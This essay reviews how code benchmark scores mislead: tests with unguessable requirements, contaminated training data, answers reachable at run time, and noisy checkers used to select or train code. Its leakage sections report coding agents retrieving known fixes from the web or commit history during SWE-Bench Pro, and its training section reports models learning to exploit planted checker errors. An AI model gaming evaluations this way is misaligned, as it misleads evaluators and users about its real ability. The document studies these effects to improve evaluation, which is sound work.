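A failed hidden test shows that the code does not meet the gold prompt's requirements. Calling this a violation of intent also requires evidence that a careful reader of the ambiguous prompt could have known about the requirement.

| Source of the requirement | Example | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| convention | sort numbers in ascending order if the prompt gives no direction | the model missed something most programmers would do |
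| context | match the date format used in the rest of the project | the model didn't look, or didn't use what it found |
| only the author's mind | sort in descending order if the first and last numbers have an even sum | that the model didn't guess an arbitrary rule |

The last example is problem 88. The original prompt, which *RFG* (2025) reproduces, states and illustrates the rule that a list is sorted in descending order if the sum of its first and last elements is even. The ambiguous prompt asks only for a sorted copy of the list, but the hidden test still requires `[2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 5, 6]` to come back in descending order, because 2 + 6 is even. All ten solutions failed. A model could hardly pass unless it remembered the HumanEval problem, so a low violation rate here would be a reason to suspect training contamination.

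Problem 161 is worse, because its hidden test contradicts the prompt. The prompt is "Swap the case of each letter, leaving non-letter characters unchanged," but the test requires `4321` for the input `1234`. The original prompt, which *Discrete Flow Matching* (2024) reproduces, includes an explicit exception that strings without letters should be reversed. Without that exception, the rule gives `1234`. All ten solutions failed the hidden test and so count as violations, although `1234` is the natural answer to the shortened prompt. Under the researchers' own procedure, deletions shouldn't steer the model towards a wrong interpretation.

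Problem 34 is less clear. NumPy's `unique` function sorts its output, while pandas' keeps the order of appearance. A related HumanEval task, problem 26, is to return only the elements that occur once, and its prompt in Hugging Face's copy of the dataset includes an instruction to keep the original order. A developer who wants sorted output from problem 34 should probably ask for it.

DevIntent has almost no requirements that a solver could learn from context, because each problem is a single function with no surrounding code. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents in simulated phone environments where the relevant facts are available. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space. The user presumably doesn't want to lose active projects or files without a backup, and the agent can check the backup status before deleting anything.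 Failing to check is a mistake even though the user never mentioned backups.

Rules that apply only under some condition seem especially hard to guess. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three models met requirements that their prompts omitted. In 41.1% of cases, a model with a given prompt met the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional ones. The models are now old, and the tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions, rather than writing code. Still, the rules missing from problems 88 and 161 are both conditional.

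### Letting the models decide

One way to judge whether a requirement can be inferred is to count how many models meet it when the prompt leaves it out. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this when auditing patches that have already passed a benchmark's tests. A language model writes new tests for requirements the old tests missed, and the reference solution must pass them.

If the auditor can quote a sentence of the prompt that states the requirement, a patch that fails the new test is wrong. In one task from the music server Navidrome, for example, the prompt requires a new database column for image paths. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch didn't create the column, but it passed because the only graded test checks how the program scans folders.

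If no sentence states the requirement, Yao and colleagues check how many models skip it. A model "skips" a requirement if most of its passing patches fail the new test. If more than half of the models skip it, the researchers attribute the failures to the prompt and don't count them. Otherwise, they treat the requirement as inferable.

By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of tasks written from scratch, have underspecified prompts. One task is to add alerts to a monitoring program, which must announce a recovery after a set number of successful checks. The prompt doesn't specify whether the success counter should reset to zero before or after the announcement. The reference solution reports 0, while all seven audited patches report 2. Both are sensible, and one more sentence in the prompt would make clear which is required.

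Applying the rule to DevIntent would attribute the failures to the prompt in most of the 25 problems where every counted solution from both models failed, which would remove most of the reported violations. But two models are too few for such a rule, and Yao and colleagues point out that it can attribute models' real mistakes to the prompt. Models may recognise a requirement but not implement it because their training rewarded only tested behaviour, or they may all misread a clear prompt in the same way.

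Richter and Papadakis give an example of a shared reading that is hard to classify. A task from the MBPP benchmark asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the tests require the largest integer. Sampling the model again wouldn't show whether the prompt or the model caused the mismatch.

### DevIntent as a relative diagnostic

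Haing and colleagues acknowledge most of the benchmark's limits. A single annotator decided what each developer intended. With five solutions per problem, each problem's rate can take only six values. The source problems are public, so the models may have seen them in training. A Claude model helped draft some of the hidden tests, which could have made Claude's rate too low. GPT-4.1 had no such advantage, but its rate was similar.

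The paper describes the rate as "a relative diagnostic, not an absolute measure" of correctness. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that another annotator would have chosen different requirements. If every model faces the same arbitrary tests, a model that scores higher may still be better at inferring what people want.

However, requirements that nobody could infer also weaken comparisons between models. Suppose half the problems have such requirements and every model fails them. Two models that violate 10% and 30% of the inferable requirements would then have overall violation rates of 55% and 65%. Both would look bad, and the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 10. These rates happen to be close to the published ones, but nobody has measured how many of DevIntent's requirements are inferable.

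On the 45 problems that count for both models, GPT-4.1's rate is 5.8 points higher, but the whole difference comes from four problems. Memorisation could also distort the comparison, since a model that has memorised HumanEval would seem to understand developers better than it does.

The rate may be more useful for comparing two ways of prompting the same model, for example with and without an instruction to list its assumptions. Even then, the problems whose requirements are arbitrary would add little information.

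### A sounder design

The most important addition would be to have several annotators judge independently whether each requirement can be inferred. Research on ambiguous requirements documents offers a model. In *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011) had at least 13 people interpret each of 200 passages containing a pronoun such as "it". For one passage, 12 of 13 readers chose the same meaning, while for another they split 7 to 6. The researchers treated an ambiguity as harmless only if the share of readers who chose one meaning exceeded a threshold, which can be set higher for safety-critical systems.

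For code, the annotators could read the ambiguous prompt and write down the output they expect for the hidden test's input. They should do this blind, without having seen the gold prompt or the hidden test. Their answers could come out in three ways:

- **Most agree with the hidden test.** The requirement is inferable, and failing the test is good evidence of a mistake.
- **They split.** The prompt allows several answers, so the test should accept all of them or the authors should drop it.
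- **Most agree on a different answer.** The test contradicts the natural reading of the prompt, as probably in problem 161.

DevIntent has roughly 100 hidden requirements, so 13 readers would have to write about 1,300 short answers. That is a lot for a pilot study but manageable for a benchmark that many people use. If a task includes a codebase, the readers also need access to it.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did part of this. Two independent experts checked that a solver could discover each requirement without "tricks" and that no requirement just reflected the author's preferences, and everyone had to agree before a scenario was accepted. The researchers also kept only scenarios that at least one leading model passed and at least one failed. A pass shows the requirements are achievable, which DevIntent's reference solutions can't show because their authors worked from the full prompt. But the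 drafts included the answers, so the experts' review wasn't blind. As with VeriCode, the difficulty filter probably lowers the scores.

It would also help to test the models with the gold prompt as a control. If a model fails a hidden test even when the prompt states the requirement, the cause isn't a failure to infer intent. DevIntent reports no such control. Its problems are easy enough that both models would probably pass most of the tests with the gold prompt, but the control would matter more on harder tasks.

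Requirements that nobody can infer could still be used to test whether a model notices that something is missing. The right response is then to ask a question or state an assumption. *HumanEvalComm* (2024) takes this approach, using HumanEval prompts edited by hand to be ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, and evaluates how well models communicate about the problem. DevIntent's template requires models to return only the function, without explanation, so a model that noticed the gap had little room to mention it.

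Some systems decide whether to ask a clarifying question by generating several programs and checking whether they behave differently. Richter and Papadakis simulated this with GPT-4.1-mini on underspecified tasks. In 11% to 50% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, the simulated system gave a wrong solution without asking a question, because all the programs were based on the same assumption.

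## How answers leak to the model

A correct program passes its tests whether the model worked out the answer or had already seen it. People use benchmark scores to predict how well a model will do on new problems, and passes that come from answers the model had seen make that prediction too high.

Answers can leak to a model through training contamination, where its training data contains benchmark problems, tests or solutions, or through run-time leakage, where it can access the answer during evaluation. The table divides training contamination into three routes because a method that detects one can miss another.

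| Route | Example | What would count as evidence | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in the training data | a bug fix from a public repository | matching text in the data, or a model that reproduces details it couldn't infer | higher on the copied problems |
| Reworded copy | the same exercise with new names or in another language | a reader judges that learning one is enough to solve the other | higher on the copied problems and often on similar ones |
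| Discussion of the answer | release notes that name a new parameter | the model mentions a detail that the notes contain and the prompt doesn't | higher mainly where tests require unstated details |
| Answer reachable during the test | a later version of the code | the agent's log shows it fetching the answer | higher for agents that look |

Sometimes the answer is in the task description. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding by Aleithan and colleagues that 32.67% of successful patches involved a solution already present in the issue text or comments. Such a task mostly tests whether a model can put a given fix in the right place.

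### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to look for the benchmark in the training data. Few developers publish that data, so Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, studied open models trained on two public collections, The Pile and The Stack. For each reference solution in HumanEval and MBPP, they searched in four steps:

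1. Slide a window as long as the solution through the training files, one character at a time, and score each passage by how few single-character edits would turn it into the solution.
2. Keep the 500 closest passages.
3. Compare those with the solution again using Dolos, a plagiarism detector that compares syntax trees and so ignores variable names and spacing.
4. Take the higher of the two scores. A score of 100 counts as "seen".

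| | HumanEval solutions seen | MBPP solutions seen |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| The Stack | 18.9% | 20.8% |

The makers of The Stack had already removed text that matched either benchmark, but many copies remained.

The search makes errors in both directions. It misses correct solutions that differ from the reference, and it covered only part of each collection. It also finds false matches. One MBPP task is to count the positive numbers in a list, and Dolos gave a perfect score to a function that counts values of zero or less, because the two syntax trees have the same shape. (The reference solution is also wrong, since it counts zero as positive.)

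*Quantifying Contamination* is now mainly of historical interest because its models are small and old. A later search, *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), covered 83 software engineering benchmarks and found average leakage of 4.8% for Python, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++, which the paper calls minimal. But a few benchmarks could have leaked badly without raising the average much, and the search looked for near-duplicate text, so it would miss most reworded copies.

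### Comparing seen and unseen problems

A copy in the training data doesn't necessarily help a model, so Riddell and colleagues compared each model's results on problems with and without a match in that data. StarCoderBase, trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems that had a match there and 33.8% of the other 396.

Besides the model's memory, the gap might also reflect difficulty, because simple exercises appear on many websites and the problems with copies could therefore be easier. A test of this explanation used the same 104 problems with CodeGen-NL, a model trained on The Pile, which contains only two of them. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of these problems and 19.6% of MBPP as a whole, so for that model they were harder than average.

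StarCoderBase scored 41.6% on MBPP, but it would have scored 33.8% if it had done only as well on the 104 seen problems as on the rest. So exposure probably added about eight points, or more if the seen problems really are harder. The same check is weaker for HumanEval, because The Pile also contains about half of the 31 problems found in The Stack.

A model can fail a task even when its training data contains programs similar to the solution. One MBPP task is to find the closest number smaller than n, and the reference solution is `return N - 1`. StarCoderBase failed it despite being trained on ten or more similar programs. Code that subtracts one from a number is common, but usually nothing connects it to this question.

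### Reworded copies

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model gains from training on copies of test problems that text matching can't find. They had a language model rewrite the HumanEval problems and solutions with different names, style and code, then trained CodeLlama 13B on the result. Its HumanEval score rose from 36.0% to 81.1%. Training only on translations into C raised it to 48.2%.

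They then tested three detection methods on 100 pairs of original and reworded problems, mixed with 100 unrelated pairs:

- **Text overlap** looks for a run of ten words that two texts share. It found none of the reworded copies.
- **Embedding search** turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers tried two embedding models. Both worked well on Python rewrites but less well on the C translations, where one of them did worse than guessing. Someone also has to choose how similar is too similar, and the right threshold varies by subject.
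- **Embedding search with a judge** passes the closest matches to a strong language model, which decides whether they are the same problem. It found nearly all the copies, in both languages.

The 81.1% is close to a worst case, since the training set contained a rewrite of every test problem. But Yang and colleagues also found reworded copies of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in a real training set, CodeAlpaca, whose exercises were generated by an OpenAI model. One of the 21 is a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n. Anyone could write that exercise without copying HumanEval, so it's debatable whether it counts as contamination.

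In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Olmo 3, a recent model with published training data. They searched all of the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest, and had a language model judge the closest matches. Every MBPP problem and 76% of a set of problems from the contest site Codeforces had at least one semantic duplicate, meaning a training item that teaches enough to solve the problem. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed 0.57% of those for MBPP.

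These rates are lower bounds for the training data because the researchers searched only a sample of it. But their definition is broad and includes items that pose a more general problem than the test does. Their example is a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written for their own reasons. The 100% for MBPP therefore partly reflects how ordinary its problems are.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on copies of half of the MBPP problems, with these results:

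| Further training | MBPP, copied half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| reworded copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Exact copies helped mainly on the copied problems, as expected from memorisation. Reworded copies helped about equally on both halves and also raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points. That looks more like learning to program, although each figure has a standard error of more than three points. On a story-reasoning benchmark, the gain did not carry over to a related test, so the paper's title fits that benchmark better than the coding results.

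### Comparing old and new problems

When a model's training data is secret, evaluators can compare its scores on problems published before and after the data was collected. The model can't have trained on the later problems, so if its score drops sharply at that date, it probably trained on some of the older ones.

LiveCodeBench is the best-known benchmark built to limit such leaks. It keeps collecting new problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared. Each problem has a reference solution and a program that generates inputs, so evaluators can also make new tests (Jain, 2026, *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*).

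A drop in score after the training cutoff can also mean that the newer problems are harder. Running a model with a later cutoff on the same problems helps separate the two causes, because only harder problems would lower both models' scores. Problems published after the cutoff may still have leaked, since developers may continue training a model after the date they announce, and a new contest problem may be an old one with a different story.

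*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) introduced LBPP, a new Python benchmark on which leading models scored up to 43% worse than on HumanEval. But LBPP is harder by design, with problems filtered using models, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from leakage.

*DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, found no relationship between pass rates and either a bug's age or its repository's popularity. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because all the bugs have public fixes that the models could have seen. *DDBench* also compared 204 passing patches with the developers' fixes. Of these, 44 shared no line with the fix, while 38 of the 155 that could be analysed in detail made logically equivalent edits. Similarity is hard to interpret, because a small bug may have only one natural fix and a model can write a remembered fix in different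 words.

### Asking the model what it remembers

A completion probe gives the model part of a benchmark item and asks for the rest. It is hard to tell whether a correct answer was remembered or guessed. In a study cited by *Cross-Context Verification*, models saw only the text of an issue and had to name the file that needed changing. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on repositories outside it. So models can often guess the file from the issue, and only the difference between the two rates suggests memory. Even that difference could come from familiarity with a famous project rather than with the benchmark.

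Other methods measure how much probability a model gives to the exact text of a test item, since models tend to give higher probability to text from their training data. These probabilities aren't available for most commercial models. Riddell and colleagues add that such methods are unreliable if the training data contained only one copy of the item.

A canary string is a long random string that benchmark authors put in their files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, at least one marked file was in its training data. But the method works only if developers run the filter, and it misses copies that lack the string. The repositories used to build SWE-bench were public long before the benchmark, so their files contain no canary.

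### OpenAI's probes of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI ran a more persistent probe on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns of questioning to draw out what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about each task. GPT-5 had the task's description, tests and gold patch. It could change its approach after each answer and write the opening words of the tested model's reply.

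After every turn, a judge model rated how much the answer revealed that was specific to the task and new to the conversation. For the cases rated "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. Researchers then read the examples they published, which include one from each model:

| Model | What the prompt gave | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | the task's ID and part of its title | the condition that the fix adds to Django's login code |
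| Claude Opus 4.5 | the task's ID and a description of the change | the file, the function and a comment, word for word, from the code that the fix deletes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | the task's ID | details of the task's text and the fix, including line numbers |

The Gemini example is the most convincing because the task's ID contains nothing about the bug except the project's name. Claude could have learned its answer from an old copy of the astropy library, since the comment and the code beneath it predate the fix.

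GPT-5.2's answer differs slightly from the gold patch, although OpenAI describes it as an exact match. The task is to avoid a database query when no username is given. GPT-5.2 reproduced the condition `if username is None or password is None`, including the password check, which the prompt didn't mention. However, it put the condition before the line that looks for the username under another name, such as an email address, while the gold patch puts it after that line. GPT-5.2's version would reject some valid logins, so remembering most of a fix isn't always enough to pass.

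### The `edit_only` case

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. One of them concerns Django's model formsets, which are groups of forms for editing several database records at once. The issue asks for a way to stop them from creating new records. The developers added a parameter called `edit_only`, and the hidden tests use it in calls like this:

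```python
modelformset_factory(Author, fields="__all__", edit_only=True)
```

The prompt doesn't require that name, so these tests have the same fault as the pylint test that imports `get_annotation`.

GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter name while working on the task and passed. Its reasoning mentions an "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and information from Django's release notes. A test like this normally rejects correct solutions, but a model that has memorized Django's later changes can still pass.

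A model that has never seen SWE-bench can still learn the required name from release notes. These are ordinary documentation, so a developer who removed every copy of the benchmark from the training data would probably keep them. Remembering the name would have helped little if the tests had accepted any reasonable one.

The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so the combination of a faulty test and a remembered detail in these tasks added at most about six points to GPT-5.2's score. The increase may be smaller, since some of the names and behaviours may have been guessable.

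### How much of a score comes from memory

OpenAI's examples show that all three models had seen at least some of the material, but not how much of their scores came from it. OpenAI didn't publish the number of tasks each model recalled. A model may also be able to solve a task it remembers without that memory, and details that emerge after 15 turns of expert questioning may play no part in an ordinary attempt.

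In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recall details of SWE-bench Verified tasks. They revealed each task to a model a little at a time, without the code, and had human experts check its output for correct details that weren't in the prompt. Every model they evaluated recalled something specific on more than 65% of the tasks and parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes the names of files and functions, which a model can sometimes guess.

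GPT-5.4-mini solved only 46.8% of the tasks in the same study, so it recalled something and still failed on at least 18% of all tasks.

To estimate how much familiarity with the repositories helps models, Chen and colleagues reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, without changing the program's behaviour. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by 11.2 points, GPT-5.1's by 8.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's by 6.0. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 14.4-point drop covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to arrive at the same patch.

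These drops probably overstate the effect of having seen the benchmark. The disguise can also remove useful meaning from names. It could turn Django's `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite`, which would slow down a human developer too. Knowing Django well is also an advantage at work, even though it won't help with a company's private code.

As a control, the researchers disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model's score stayed at 17.27%, and they conclude that the disguise itself doesn't make tasks harder. But the model solved only 19 of these tasks, so a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, and chance could hide a drop that small.

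*BenchChecker* (2026) instead removed the tasks it classified as contaminated and recalculated the scores of the top ten submissions. Scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original value on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages. As with StarCoderBase, they might have fallen partly because the removed tasks were easier. The drops were largest on tasks that take a person one to four hours, and *BenchChecker* infers that models rely more on memory when the problem is hard. That is plausible, but SWE-bench Verified has only a few dozen such tasks, so removing a handful can change the score a lot.

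AI companies now acknowledge the problem in their announcements. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI attached a warning about memorisation to the SWE-Bench Pro score on its GPT-5.5 launch page. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench variants for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and excluded the flagged problems from its headline scores.

### Answers within reach during the test

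A coding agent works in a copy of the project's repository, which stores the history of changes alongside the code. If the copy still includes changes made after the bug report, the fix is among them. An agent with internet access may also find the fix on the project's public page. Such leaks have affected both SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro.

Run-time leakage is easier to detect than memorization because fetching an answer leaves a record. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, had a model read the logs of 731 SWE-Bench Pro attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 without telling it which had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the web and less often from the repository's history.

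Jain, writing for the coding-tool company Cursor, then reran the benchmark with the history hidden and internet access restricted. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a percentage point.

Opus 4.8 passed about 55% of all tasks after retrieving the fix, by the log reader's count (63% of the 87.1% it passed). Closing these routes lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could probably have solved about three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix, though it may have remembered some fixes from training. Counting how often an agent looks up answers would greatly exaggerate how much the lookups raise its score.

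Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company did so because some models had copied solutions from the commit history.

Replacing SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE changed the order of the leading agents in the index. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro. After the replacement, its overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Codex may have gained because it had looked up fewer answers than other agents, which would be consistent with the smaller gaps Jain found for GPT models. But the two benchmarks contain different tasks, so leakage may explain only part of the change.

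### Remedies and their costs

Using only problems newer than the model prevents most training contamination, including the kind that comes from release notes. But models released a year apart then face different problems, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The sets are also often small, and with 110 tasks, a score of 17% has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. The problems stay fresh only until developers train the next generation of models.

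Private tasks stay useful for longer, but outsiders can't check them for faulty tests or repeat the results. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the tasks to the company that runs it, and they stay unseen only if the company doesn't train on them. Publishing some of the tasks, as ExpertCrowd-SWE does, lets others judge their quality but exposes those examples.

To address run-time leakage, evaluators can remove the answer from the environment. SWE-bench's maintainers have stripped later history from its images (the packaged environments in which the agents work). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a similar setup that deletes everything after the original issue and also blocks the network. Both keep the earlier history, which developers use to find out why code looks the way it does. Jain's setup and the one in the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress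 on SWE-Bench Pro* hide all history until grading, which is safer but deprives agents of that legitimate source of information. Blocking the network also prevents agents from reading online documentation.

The Center for AI Safety warns that the official SWE-Bench Pro images in one widely used registry may still be unpatched. Two groups can therefore run what looks like the same benchmark and get very different scores. Composer 2.5's scores in Jain's two setups differed by more than 20 points. When evaluators publish a score, they should state which version of the images they used and what the agent could access.

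Evaluators can also leave the internet on and check for cheating afterwards. In the index described by Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, agents can go online during software tasks that aren't public, but an attempt scores zero if they look up the original solution. A program searches each log for clear violations and sends doubtful cases to a language model. Another benchmark in the index has public tasks, and an agent could find one online by searching for its canary string, a code that helps developers keep the benchmark out of training data. The judge's instructions list this kind of search as cheating.

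This approach lets agents work much as they would in practice, but it adds another checker that can be wrong. It also can't detect a fix that the model remembers, because nothing in the log would show where the fix came from. Artificial Analysis also changed the index's software engineering benchmark three times between June and November 2026, from SWE-Bench Pro to DeepSWE and then to two versions of FrontierCode, so an agent's score from May can't be compared with one from November.

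## Choosing and training on a checker's verdicts

A checker's mistakes do more harm when its verdicts select code or train a model than when they only produce a score. If a checker accepts wrong code, the model's score may be too high, but anyone who knows the checker's error rates can correct it. When a coding tool generates programs until one passes, the user gets that particular program and can't tell from the error rates whether it is wrong. In training, a false pass makes the model more likely to write the same kind of wrong code again.

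### How many passing solutions are correct

As the earlier comparison of a weak and a strong model showed, the share of passing solutions that are correct depends on the model as well as the checker. If a model solves a task with probability p, and the checker accepts a share a of correct solutions and a share b of wrong ones, it is the correct passes divided by all passes:

$$\frac{a\,p}{a\,p + b\,(1-p)}$$

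If a checker accepts every correct solution and 10% of wrong ones, then a = 1 and b = 0.1. When the model solves the task 20% of the time, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 71%. When it solves the task only 1% of the time, the share falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%.

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Average attempts until one passes | Passing solutions that are correct |
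|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 99% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 71% |
| 5% | 6.9 | 34% |
| 1% | 9.2 | 9% |

The checker is the same in every row, but on the hardest task the model writes 99 wrong programs for each correct one, and about ten of those 99 pass. For 90% of the passing programs on that task to be correct, the checker could accept at most about one in 900 wrong programs.

On a single task, a program that passes on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. But more attempts change which tasks end up with a passing program. Suppose a model faces 100 tasks that it solves 20% of the time and 100 that it solves 1% of the time. With one attempt per task, about 39 programs pass and 21 of them are correct. If the model keeps trying until every task has a passing program, 81 of the 200 are correct. The extra attempts add about 60 correct programs and 100 wrong ones,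 mostly on the hard tasks. The same checker would score all 200 tasks as solved.

False rejections do less damage here. If b is zero, every passing program is correct, and false rejections only increase the number of attempts needed. If b is 0.1 and the checker also rejects half of the correct solutions, the share of passing programs that are correct falls from 71% to 56%.

### Sampling until HumanEval's tests pass

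Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP to select programs, and the larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check whether those programs were correct. For each model they calculated the accuracy it would reach with unlimited attempts.

Weaker models had a lower ceiling, because more of their passing programs were wrong. Several couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

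Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval show why. On the easy 58% of tasks, 87% of its attempts were correct, compared with 13% on the hard 42%. The original tests accepted about a quarter of its wrong programs. By the formula above, 96% of passing programs are correct on the easy tasks but only 37% on the hard ones. One attempt per task gives a correct program for 56% of tasks and a wrong program that passes for 11%. Unlimited attempts raise these to 72% and 28%, so the extra attempts add slightly more wrong programs than correct ones.

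Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bug does. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, then by these figures, it is best to stop after two attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with free computing. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all. In an exception they couldn't explain, Code Llama's share of false passes rose slowly with the number of attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when bugs did little harm.

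The measured ceilings may be somewhat too low, because the larger test suites also reject some acceptable programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) audited 2,821 programs written by a small model, all of which had passed MBPP's original tests but failed the MBPP+ ones. Of these programs, 48% were definitely wrong. The others failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, unstated conventions or time limits. Stroebl and colleagues had removed the tasks with the most obvious faults of this kind, so the error in their results is probably smaller.

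A newer experiment found the same effect with a much stronger model. Gozel had Claude Sonnet 5 write solutions to four small tasks in 12 rounds of eight, keeping the best two from each round as a starting point for the next. The score combined visible tests with the verdict of a model judge. In one task, the function had to merge intervals that touch, such as (1, 2) and (2, 3). In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests. The winning program also merged (1, 2) and (3, 4), which don't touch, and no visible test included such a pair. On two other tasks, the model wrote correct code from the first round, so there were no wrong programs for the selection to favour.

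Both experiments used tests that people had written or checked. A coding tool often has to write its own tests, and these can be far too strict. In VerifierBench, checkers written by models rejected 30% to 79% of valid solutions. Rejecting so many correct programs raises the share of incorrect ones among those that pass.

### Training on random errors

In reinforcement learning on code, a model writes several solutions to a task, tests give each one a reward, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The experiments below use GRPO, a method that compares each reward with the others for the same task:

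$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

A positive advantage makes a solution more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If two of eight solutions pass, those two each get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. A false pass gets the same 1.73 as a correct solution that passes. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

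Rad, Filom and colleagues (*Rate or Fate?*, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the test verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
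| 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

In their theory, the model improves if the checker accepts a larger share of correct solutions than of wrong ones, and the checker's errors mostly slow that improvement. If the checker accepts a larger share of wrong solutions than of correct ones, the model gets worse, as in the last row. Rad and colleagues trained for only two passes over the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

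The difference between the pass rates of correct and wrong programs is 0.3 with either 70% false rejections or 70% false passes, but false passes did more harm. The formula for passing solutions suggests why. A checker whose only errors are false rejections rewards only correct programs. With 70% false passes, only about 17% of the rewarded programs are correct when 12.8% of attempts are. The theory predicts that false rejections do more harm late in a long training run, when few wrong programs are left to accept.

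Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that moderate noise in test results did little harm. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and reversed the test results of every solution in a random share of groups. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's average test score stayed within one percentage point of the score without noise, although the confidence interval includes a loss of almost three points. Reversing 30% lowered the score by about two points, and reversing 40% lowered it sharply.

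A reversed group pushes the model in exactly the opposite direction, so it cancels out one accurate group. With 20% of groups reversed, 60% of the average push remains, still in the right direction. Reversing 10% of the solutions individually did more harm, lowering performance by almost four points, though that result comes from one or two runs per model.

### Errors that repeat

Real tests make systematic errors rather than random ones. A test that omits a certain input accepts the same wrong program every time, so the errors don't average out over training.

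At worst, the model learns to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on arithmetic problems by planting errors in the checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word, accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026). When a planted error worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

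The weak tests in MBPP did much less harm. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the three or so original tests, the other for passing about a hundred from MBPP+. The original tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training. On tasks kept out of training, the two versions ended only 0.2 points apart, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely given the data. Two other small models gave similar results.

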